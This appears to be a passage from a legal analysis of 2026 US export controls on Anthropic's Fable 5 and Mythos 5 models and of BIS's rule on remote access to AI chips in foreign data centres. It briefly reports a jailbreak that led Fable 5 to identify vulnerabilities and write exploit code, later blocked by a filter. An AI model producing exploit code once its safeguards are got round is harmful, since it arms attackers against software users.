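The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government's supporters thought the risk was much more serious. The level of risk matters to whether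 the restriction was wise, but it does not make providing the service an export.

### What the letter covered

Lutnick required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He used the EAR's definitions of those terms and included deemed exports, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A foreign person is, broadly, any individual who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected resident, or any company not organised under US law. The requirement therefore covered a Canadian engineer working on a temporary visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

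The letter referred to sending, transferring or releasing "the model" but left open whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief on pending legislation, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, points out that Lutnick did not specify which layer of the model he was controlling. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and an ordinary user receives only the output. If the letter covered only the weights, Anthropic could have kept serving customers worldwide, as long as no foreign employee had access to the weights.

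Anthropic assumed that the letter covered ordinary use, which was the safer reading because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown reads it the same way in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce's second letter is good evidence for this reading. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and "their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Most of those organisations presumably used the model through an online service, so they would have needed no exemption if the requirement covered only the weights. Officials also met Anthropic's staff repeatedly after the shutdown and could have corrected a misreading. Commerce probably regarded access as an export, though outside lawyers have had to guess at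 its reasoning.

### What a user would have to receive

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and BIS had classed some weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. A foreign Anthropic employee who can open the weights file has probably received a release of technology. But a control limited to weights would affect few people, and Rozenshtein notes that they might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

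Export control law is much harder to apply to ordinary users. If the user is a foreigner in the United States, Commerce has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Suppose an engineer from Eastlake in Shanghai visits California and asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a payroll program. She gets back a corrected program and learns nothing about the model's weights, architecture or source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release.

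If she asks the same question from Shanghai, Commerce does not need the deemed export rule, because sending an item out of the country is an ordinary export. But it still has to identify the item that was exported. The model stayed on its server and only the answer left the country, so Commerce would have to argue either that the answer contains part of the model or that an answer can itself be a controlled item.

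Commerce might base the first argument on distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' capabilities this way, so it could hardly dismiss the concern. The essay responds by comparing the model to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring a model under it.

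This is a good answer for the engineer with the payroll bug. It is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions and uses the outputs to train a competing model, because the laboratory is actually carrying out the extraction. But distillation reproduces a model's behaviour without copying its weights, and the risk would better justify limiting bulk queries than banning every foreign user.

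The second argument fits existing law better. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet ECRA's definition of technology. If Fable 5 gave Eastlake working instructions for a controlled chipmaking process, Anthropic would have sent technology to China, much as if an employee had emailed it. BIS left this possibility open in its 2014 letter on cloud software.

On that theory, though, only particular answers are exports. Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than a category of answers, and Mayer Brown observes that he did not say which controlled items the models were necessary for. A ban on all foreign use would have to be justified as a precaution, on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they could. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are at most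 "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was so widely available. That defence seems weaker, because Anthropic had released a service and kept the weights private. It could not easily argue both that its users never received the model and that it had already distributed the model to the public.

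### Why a worldwide requirement was new

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, reexports or transfers if there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, so it did not matter that BIS was not enforcing any control list entry for AI models.

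The section concerns military intelligence in specific countries. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick named the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models, but did not explain how they would use them. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave that finding a factual basis. But it calls it unprecedented to rely on these grounds for a licence requirement that applied to every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

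Earlier is-informed letters were narrower. BIS sent them to Nvidia, for instance, about certain products going to China. The June letter cut off even the UK government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce could reply that diversion often starts in a friendly country, since somebody in Shanghai can use an account opened in Toronto. That is a fair reason to look beyond China, but it would also support a worldwide ban on almost any online service, and the list of countries in section 744.22 would then limit very little.

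The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies. It is not limited to military intelligence, so it suits a worldwide requirement better. Commerce had never used it, according to an export control expert cited in a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Commerce apparently has to complete an identification process, including public notice and comment, before it can impose these controls. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

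In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which other departments review. That is a reasonable defence of a letter under section 744.22(b), but it does not obviously work for section 4817, because Congress gave several departments the job of identifying technologies under that section.

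Commerce therefore had one power it could use quickly, but only for particular countries, and a broader one that required a slower procedure. Neither would have helped if giving access to a model was not an export.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to set the directive aside. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

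ECRA's exemption from most of that Act was an obvious obstacle to the last claim. Legion probably had a better chance with an ultra vires argument. Such arguments rarely succeed, but arguing that nothing had been exported is more promising than objecting to weak evidence or poor procedure.

Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from regulation. Congress carried this protection over into ECRA, so Legion could have made this argument under either statute, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes the protection as a limit that the EAR lack.

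No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and had chosen to negotiate.

In the withdrawal letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for the models, including for deemed exports (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He noted that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he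 set no criteria for doing so, as Legion's lawyers complain in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Commerce thus dropped the restriction but still claimed the power to impose it. That claim may be enough in practice, since a company that has 90 minutes to act and faces criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue later. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The episode is much weaker as legal precedent, because it consists of letters to one company and no court reviewed them. BIS also kept its three contrary advisory opinions on its website throughout, and Mayer Brown takes RASA as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not already have power over remote access.

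### Models and rented chips

People who query Fable 5 and people who rent a chip both use something they do not possess. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that, with a model, "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses the border. That description also fits the rental of 500 servers to Eastlake.

The law treats remote access to a model differently from remote access to a chip because model weights are software or technology, while a chip is a commodity. Under the EAR, a person can export technology by revealing it, without handing over any object, so Commerce can at least argue about how much a model's answers reveal. The EAR contain no concept of releasing a commodity. A court that accepted the distillation argument would be holding that answers can disclose a model, which would not help BIS with Eastlake's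 servers.

The theory about dangerous answers does not apply well to remote chip use either. A company that offers a model can send a customer information the customer did not have, whereas a chip operator sends back only what the customer's own program and data produce.

BIS is in a stronger position with chips in one respect, because it can regulate the delivery of servers to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster describe its November 2026 rule on data centres as an end-use control. A model running in Virginia, however, has not left the United States. If Anthropic copied the weights to a data centre in Tokyo to serve customers nearby, that would be an export, and BIS could try to control who used the model there, as it now does for chips. It would need an end-use control or another is-informed letter, because it removed model weights from the control list in November.

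## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access require?

For rented chips, BIS relies on section 744.24 of the EAR, which it added on 19 November 2026. The section is an end-use control, so a seller may need a licence because of what the buyer will do with the chips, even if it could otherwise send them to that country freely. A company needs a licence if all of the following are true:

- It exports, reexports or transfers in-country an advanced AI chip or a related item.
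- It has "knowledge" that the item is going to a data centre that will provide direct or indirect access to computing power.
- The volume of computing power is "significant", which means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP.
- The data centre will provide it to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to deliver AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. That requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, and BIS now applies the same test to the customers of the company that receives the chips.

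The restrictions apply to data centres anywhere abroad that serve companies from Group D:5 countries. China matters most here, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries in the group, including Iran, North Korea and Sudan. Johnson incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in those countries.

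### The items and the seller's knowledge

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers chips in ECCN 3A090, computers in 4A090, and the .z entries for other products that contain such chips. It also covers the associated software and technology. The main exclusion is high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The control includes the less powerful chips in 3A090.b, although the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries probably does not. A seller might therefore be able to send .b chips to an ordinary Malaysian data centre without a licence, but need one if the data centre has a large Chinese customer.

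Whether a seller breaks the rule depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. A seller that delivers servers to a Tokyo operator that seems to have only Japanese customers does not break the rule if the operator signs up a Chinese company a year later. As elsewhere in the EAR, though, a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls part of a customer, even through another company. That inquiry is wider than the licence test. A Shanghai fund's 15 per cent stake in a Singaporean start-up does not by itself give the start-up a Chinese ultimate parent, but a seller or operator would still want to know about the fund, because a small shareholding can come with other forms of control.

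The rule probably makes the most difference in countries such as Japan, where the destination alone generally does not trigger a licence requirement for chips. It covers deals like Tencent's $1.2 billion rental from a Japanese operator. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because delivering a chip to one is not an export.

### Which customers count

The rule covers "indirect" access, so it still applies if an operator rents to Eastlake, the invented Shanghai company, through a reseller in Singapore. It also applies if the operator contracts with Eastlake's Singaporean subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The words "to or for" seem to cover both an operator that lets Eastlake train a model on its machines and one that trains the model on Eastlake's behalf.

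Because the rule regulates access to computing power, it also fits ordinary rentals better than BIS's May 2025 policy statement did. The bigger change is that, under section 744.24, an operator may need a licence even if it knows that its Chinese customer is a drug company simulating proteins. The earlier statement applied only to training, and only if someone knew that the model would serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. BIS reasons that computing power on this scale can train or run models capable of supporting military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage or weapons development.

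A test based on quantity is much easier to apply than one based on purpose, because an operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer but may have no reliable way to learn what the customer will do with a finished model. However, a quantity test also means BIS has to deal with a lot of harmless commercial work.

### How much computing power is "significant"

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s that reaches the threshold is:

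12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre could provide a Chinese customer with at most 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 |

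The 500 servers that Eastlake wants contain 4,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 63 million, more than five times the threshold. The real rentals had higher totals. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia came to nearly seven times the threshold if they were all B200s. Tencent's 15,000 chips would be about 20 times the threshold even if they were all H100s.

A customer can still do serious work below the limit. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which is about as fast as the H100 for this purpose. The same job would take about five months on 757 chips running without a break. The limit would have slowed that project but not prevented it. It would restrict a company trying to match the largest models of 2026 much more.

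Because TPP measures speed, the threshold appears to limit how much capacity a customer has at one time, however long the contract lasts. Renting 700 H100s for a year would fall below it, while renting 800 for a week would exceed it. As chips get faster, a fixed threshold also allows fewer of them.

BIS's introduction to the rule leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of an operator's Chinese customers together. It refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to supplying "an entity". Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 400 H100s to Eastlake and another 400 to an unrelated company in Beijing. Each customer has about half the permitted amount, but together they have a TPP of about 12.7 million. A cautious operator would count the combined total.

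### Linked data centres

An operator also can't stay under the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so the buildings can be far apart.

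Suppose an operator gives Eastlake 300 H100s at each of three sites, in Kuala Lumpur, Johor and Jakarta. Each site provides a TPP of about 4.7 million. If the operator runs the sites as one system, the total is about 14.2 million and the rule applies. If the sites are genuinely separate, each is well below the threshold.

Large cloud companies normally connect their sites, partly so that customers can move work between them. A company with data centres in ten countries may therefore have to add up the computing power that all of them provide to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advise such companies to consider separating the computing power that serves those customers from the rest. They also see the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for public comments.

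### From shipment to use

The rule would have little effect on existing data centres if it applied only to new deliveries. BIS therefore also requires a licence if, after the original export, a data centre "starts providing" significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre's owner or operator, or any "other party making the transfer", must obtain the licence.

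The rule treats the new service as an in-country transfer of the chips, which can happen without anyone moving them. When an operator that has been serving local banks begins to supply a large Chinese customer, it changes the chips' end use from one the rule permits to one that needs a licence. BIS regulates that change much as it would regulate the sale of the servers to a new owner. Whether ECRA supports this treatment is a separate question.

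The operator has this duty even if it did not buy the chips from an American company and was not a party to the original export. Someone who bought used servers from a bankrupt Malaysian start-up, for example, would have the same duty.

This part of the rule is in one way easier to enforce than the part that applies to sellers. A seller can often say it did not know who the buyer's future customers would be, but an operator signs the contract with its customer directly. The operator may still be mistaken about a customer that rents through a reseller or hides its ownership.

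The operator needs a licence once its service to Chinese customers exceeds the threshold, which may be long after it signs the first contract. If it rents 700 H100s to Eastlake and Eastlake later asks for 100 more, the expansion requires a licence. A takeover could apparently have the same result. If a Chinese group bought a Singaporean customer using 1,000 H100s, the data centre would from that day be supplying a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. Operators will probably want contracts that oblige customers to report changes of ownership.

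BIS names the owner and the operator as alternatives, which could complicate deals where an investment fund owns the chips and a separate company runs them. The parties would be wise to agree in advance who will apply for a licence and who can stop the service if BIS refuses the licence.

### Operators that already had Chinese customers

Some data centres were providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions".

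Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it. BIS took an average of 62 days on the applications it processed in 2025. At that speed, an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect would get an answer in about the third week of January. One that waited until 19 January, when the comment period closes, would need an answer within 29 days.

It is less clear what happens to an operator that misses the deadline. Losing access to new chips would be a serious penalty for a growing cloud company, but it is not the same as saying that continuing the service is illegal. The wording may reflect a weakness in BIS's position. If Eastlake had been using the same servers since June 2026, their end use did not change on 19 November, so it is harder to identify an in-country transfer after that date.

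BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Wiley's lawyers say that, before the new rule, export controls did not stop a data centre from providing remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. That is a fair description of ordinary commercial rentals, although older restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence work still applied. An operator that relied on BIS's published opinions could reasonably object if the agency later treated those rentals as violations.

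Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, if they meet certain conditions.

### No allowance for small amounts of American content

Under section 744.24, the usual de minimis allowance for foreign-made products does not apply if someone in the supply chain knows the product is going to a data centre covered by the rule.

Suppose a Japanese manufacturer builds a $1 million computer system with $200,000 of American-made AI chips and wants to sell it to a customer in Singapore. The American share is 20 per cent, below the usual limit of 25 per cent, so the manufacturer could normally treat the system as outside the EAR. But if the manufacturer knew that the customer would use the system to provide significant computing power to Eastlake, it would need a licence because of the chips inside. Morrison Foerster call this a "see-through" provision.

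The effect may be modest for now because the foreign direct product rule already covers most advanced AI chips, regardless of their American content. The provision will matter more as American factories make more of these chips.

### Recommender systems and licence reviews

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or chooses the next video on social media, because it says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could be valuable to China's large internet companies, which need many chips to serve their users outside China.

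This is also the only point at which an operator has to know what its customer is computing, since the same H100s can rank videos or train a language model. If a Chinese video company rented 2,000 chips for its recommender system and then moved half of them to model training, the training would exceed the permitted amount and the operator would presumably need a licence. An operator that relies on the exemption would therefore be sensible to do more than get a promise in the contract, perhaps by limiting what software the customer can run.

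For everything else, BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Oddly, Eastlake's subsidiary would face a presumption of denial if it applied to buy the 500 servers for a data hall in Kuala Lumpur, but an independent operator that applied to rent the same servers to Eastlake would not face one under section 744.24.

The difference has some justification, because an independent operator can monitor or cut off its customer and keeps the chips when the contract ends. BIS could also attach conditions to a licence, as it did for H200 sales, such as banning access by military users or requiring reports on customers. Much of the rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants, since it could approve most applications or almost none under case-by-case review.

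### A Malaysian operator with a new Chinese customer

Suppose an independent operator in Kuala Lumpur bought 500 servers with 4,000 H100s in 2025 and has rented them to Malaysian banks and universities since. On 10 December 2026, it agrees to rent all 500 servers to Eastlake from 1 January 2027.

The company that sold the servers in 2025 needs no licence now. BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for ordinary deliveries to Malaysia at the time, and the seller did not know about Eastlake.

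The operator needs a licence because it will provide more than five times the threshold to a company headquartered in Shanghai, which changes the end use of the chips and counts as an in-country transfer. It must get the licence before the service starts on 1 January. Signing the contract does not appear to require a licence, but the operator would be unwise to promise a start date that doesn't depend on BIS's approval. The 90-day period does not apply, because the operator was not serving Eastlake before the rule came out.

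| What happens | Who needs a licence | For what act | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller delivers the servers in 2025 for local customers | Nobody, in practice | None | Not applicable |
| The operator rents all 4,000 chips to Eastlake from January 2027 | The operator, or the owner if that is a different company | An in-country transfer, because the end use changes | Before the service starts |
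| A supplier sends 100 more servers for Eastlake in March 2027 | The supplier | An export or reexport | Before the shipment |
| In a different version, Eastlake has rented all the servers since June 2026 | The operator | Continuing the service | 17 February 2027 |

The supplier in the third row would need a licence for two reasons. One is that advanced AI chips going to Malaysia now need a licence regardless of who the operator's customers are.

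Eastlake doesn't have to apply for anything just to log in. It could still commit an offence under ECRA by using the servers if it knew that the operator lacked a required licence. BIS would find it hard to collect a fine from a company in Shanghai, so the operator, which depends on American chips, is the easier target. BIS has also threatened to put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban them from receiving exports.

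If the operator rented Eastlake only 700 of the H100s and had no other Chinese customers, it would not need a licence under section 744.24. But it would need to keep count, because another 58 chips would take it over the limit.

### How the rule came about

Before the rule appeared, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described an early stage of officials' work on it. Its later article, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was completing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries.

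By November the administration was divided over how firmly Commerce was handling China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia that officials suspect of diverting chips. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had directed the work and written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

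The statement fits the reports of a dispute, since it suggests that BIS wanted people to know it had not written the rule. Treasury has long restricted services through its sanctions programmes, but Congress did not name it in ECRA among the departments on which the President should chiefly rely for export controls. BIS still issued the rule and has to administer it. Its licensing officers will decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, but if the press release is taken literally, they had no part in drafting those terms.

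BIS will accept public comments on the 132-page document until 19 January 2027 and can then revise the rule.

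## Can the 2018 statute support the November 2026 rule?

BIS has tied every requirement in its November 2026 rule to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, because those are the events ECRA lets it control. Under the Act, BIS can very probably refuse to let new chips go to a data centre because of who will use them. A court could accept or reject its claim that a data centre "transfers" its chips when it takes on a new customer. BIS has the least support for penalising companies over chips they exported lawfully and rented out before the rule existed. These are inferences from the Act's text and from cases about other laws.

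A judge would decide independently what ECRA means. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency formed it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. BIS has a weak claim to that weight because it first treated work for a new remote customer as a possible transfer in 2025, seven years after ECRA, and had earlier told companies that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules.

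*Loper Bright* has an exception that helps BIS, though. When Congress leaves a matter to an agency's discretion, courts check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. Much of ECRA grants this kind of discretion.

### Refusing a shipment because of the data centre's customers

Suppose a supplier applies for a license to send 500 servers to an independent operator in Tokyo, which plans to rent them all to Eastlake, the invented Shanghai company. The servers will cross a border, so the shipment is plainly an export or a reexport. The dispute is over whether BIS may base its licensing decision on who will log in to the servers later.

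Congress told the Commerce Secretary to identify end uses that threaten national security, and it let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict shipments for those uses. BIS and its predecessor have worked this way since the early 1990s, when they began requiring licences for otherwise uncontrolled goods that a seller knew were going to missile or chemical weapons projects. In October 2022 BIS did the same for certain chips and computers going into a supercomputer in China, whatever the owner planned to compute on it. BIS added the headquarters requirement in 2023 and restated it in its May guidance (BIS, 2026). Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026), BIS also considers whether a Chinese buyer will keep unauthorised remote users off the chips. For new shipments, BIS can therefore fairly call its November 2026 rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

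A challenger would reply that BIS is using its power over hardware to regulate a service. BIS is fairly open about this, writing in its introduction to the rule that the restrictions will "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to use large numbers of chips remotely. In its press release, it says the aim is to bring protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The challenger would argue that if Congress left computing services out of ECRA, BIS should not be able to control them by threatening the supply of servers.

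This objection probably fails, because every end-use control restricts goods in order to influence something else. When BIS refuses to let a machine tool go to a missile factory, it is trying to prevent missile production, which is not an export either. The legally relevant fact is that sending the machine tool requires permission, as does sending the servers to Tokyo.

Challengers have a stronger argument that the rule is too broad. Congress wanted controls used only to the extent necessary, and BIS requires a licence even for harmless commercial work. But BIS can answer that a test based on purpose would be hard to apply, and that it will review applications case by case. Courts are usually reluctant to second-guess that kind of security judgment.

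The D.C. Circuit (2022) read BIS's authority broadly when Changji Esquel challenged its addition to the Entity List. BIS had listed the company over alleged forced labour. ECRA includes human rights among its purposes, but its provision on listing foreign persons who threaten national security does not mention them. The judges relied partly on BIS's power to take any other action "necessary to carry out" the Act. They were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the decision is not a full interpretation of ECRA, but it suggests that the same court would readily uphold a control on chips.

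A foreign seller could also challenge BIS's jurisdiction over the chips themselves. A Taiwanese chip that goes directly to Japan falls under American law only through BIS's foreign direct product rule, and ECRA does not define the limits of US jurisdiction. Courts try to read ambiguous statutes so that they do not conflict with international law, which limits how far one country can regulate conduct in another. Accepting the seller's argument would threaten most of the chip controls since 2022, not only the new rule, and few judges would want to go that far. The argument is also weaker for AI chips than for the household goods that the broadest direct product rules can cover, because BIS has specifically identified the chips as a security concern.

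### Treating a new customer as a transfer

The statutory question is harder when the chips are already abroad. When the Kuala Lumpur operator switches its 500 servers from serving Malaysian banks to serving Eastlake, nothing moves and the operator keeps possession of the servers.

BIS's best answer is that Congress defined an in-country transfer by a change in "end-use or end user", without mentioning movement, ownership or possession. Suppose a Malaysian factory imports an American machine tool to make bicycle frames and later uses it to make missile casings. The tool's owner and location have not changed, but its end use has. If a transfer required a new possessor, "end-use" would add very little to the definition, because a new possessor is normally also a new end user. Courts try to avoid readings that make words in a statute redundant.

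So the fact that the servers do not move does not decide the case. A stronger objection is that their use has not changed, because the operator bought them to rent out and is still renting them out. On this view, the operator is the end user, its end use is running a commercial data centre, and neither changes when Eastlake replaces the banks as customers. Unlike the factory owner in the other example, who began using its own machine for something different, the operator is doing the same thing for somebody else.

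BIS would describe the use more specifically, as computing for Malaysian banks and then computing for a Chinese AI developer. That description is reasonable, but it would also mean that a copy shop in Kuala Lumpur with an American photocopier made an in-country transfer each time it served a new customer. BIS does not require a licence for that transfer, but Congress probably did not think of such events as transfers.

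A judge who shared that doubt could cite *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors charged a woman under a chemical weapons statute for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The statutory definition literally covered her conduct, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those chemicals a chemical weapon. By the same reasoning, the ordinary meaning of "transfer" might limit a definition that could otherwise cover almost any new use of a machine. The comparison is imperfect because *Bond* also relied on the states' traditional responsibility for local crime.

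BIS's old advisory opinions are awkward for its position here, although nobody had asked the agency about in-country transfers. In 2014 it considered foreign governments that would run encryption software on a server abroad, and it found no reexport. If new remote users could cause a transfer of the item they were using, that opinion would have been a natural place to warn the company that requested it. A challenger could add that these letters predated ECRA, and that Congress presumably accepted BIS's understanding of the terms when it wrote the statute in 2018.

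Courts sometimes presume this, but usually when the agency's interpretation was settled and well known. Three letters that do not discuss in-country transfers are weak evidence of what Congress intended. Congress also provided in ECRA that existing rules and determinations would stay in force until modified or revoked under the new Act, so it expected BIS to change some of its positions.

The in-country transfer theory fits some of the situations in the rule better than others. It works best for the Kuala Lumpur operator, because different people will be doing different work on the same machines. Suppose instead that Eastlake already rents 700 H100s, below the threshold, and asks for 100 more. The 100 get a new user, but the 700 keep the same user and the same work. BIS could plausibly claim that the 100 have been transferred, but it is hard to see how the 700 have been.

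A takeover is even harder to fit within the statute. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean customer that uses 1,000 H100s, the same engineers may keep running the same programs on the same machines. BIS would have to argue that a company becomes a different end user when its parent changes. It would also have to argue that this change happens in the country where the chips are, even if the share sale took place in Hong Kong. A court could accept the theory for the Kuala Lumpur operator but reject it for a takeover.

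### Would judges demand clearer authority?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. They are especially suspicious if the agency relies on an older statute and has never used the power before. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies to switch from coal to other sources of electricity.

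Parts of the rule look vulnerable because BIS is claiming influence over the worldwide cloud market after years of telling companies that it did not regulate computing services. But deciding which foreigners may benefit from American chips is close to BIS's core work, and the rule covers only large rentals to companies from certain countries. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal was large for one operator but small next to the roughly $430 billion of student debt relief that the Court rejected under the same doctrine in 2023.

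A challenger could also cite *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in February 2026 that the president could not impose tariffs under IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" importation, and the majority concluded that this did not include a power to tax it. But only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and the dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute of this kind. A company challenging BIS therefore could not count on five votes for the doctrine.

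A challenger might have a stronger argument based on the majority's close reading of IEEPA, in which Congress listed specific powers without mentioning tariffs. ECRA likewise lists exports, reexports and in-country transfers without mentioning remote access. Congress did mention "services" in ECRA's separate provision on Americans who help with weapons work, which is evidence against reading "transfer" to include the sale of a service.

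In the tariff case, *Learning Resources*, the justices had a particular reason to doubt that Congress had handed over its power in vague words, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Licence requirements, by contrast, are the ordinary tool of export control, and Congress plainly gave BIS the power to impose them. The argument from *Learning Resources* is therefore much stronger against treating a new customer as a transfer than against refusing a new shipment.

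### What Congress's debate over remote access implies

Congress is considering RASA, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which seems strange if BIS already has that power. According to Latham & Watkins, Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train AI models on chips they reach remotely. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026), by the law firm Freshfields, also says that the bill "would extend" BIS's authority.

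Supporters of the rule can reply that legislators often pass bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, presented RASA as such a bill when he said it "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing. But in the same statement he said the bill would bring the law "into the digital age", which sounds more like a change than a clarification.

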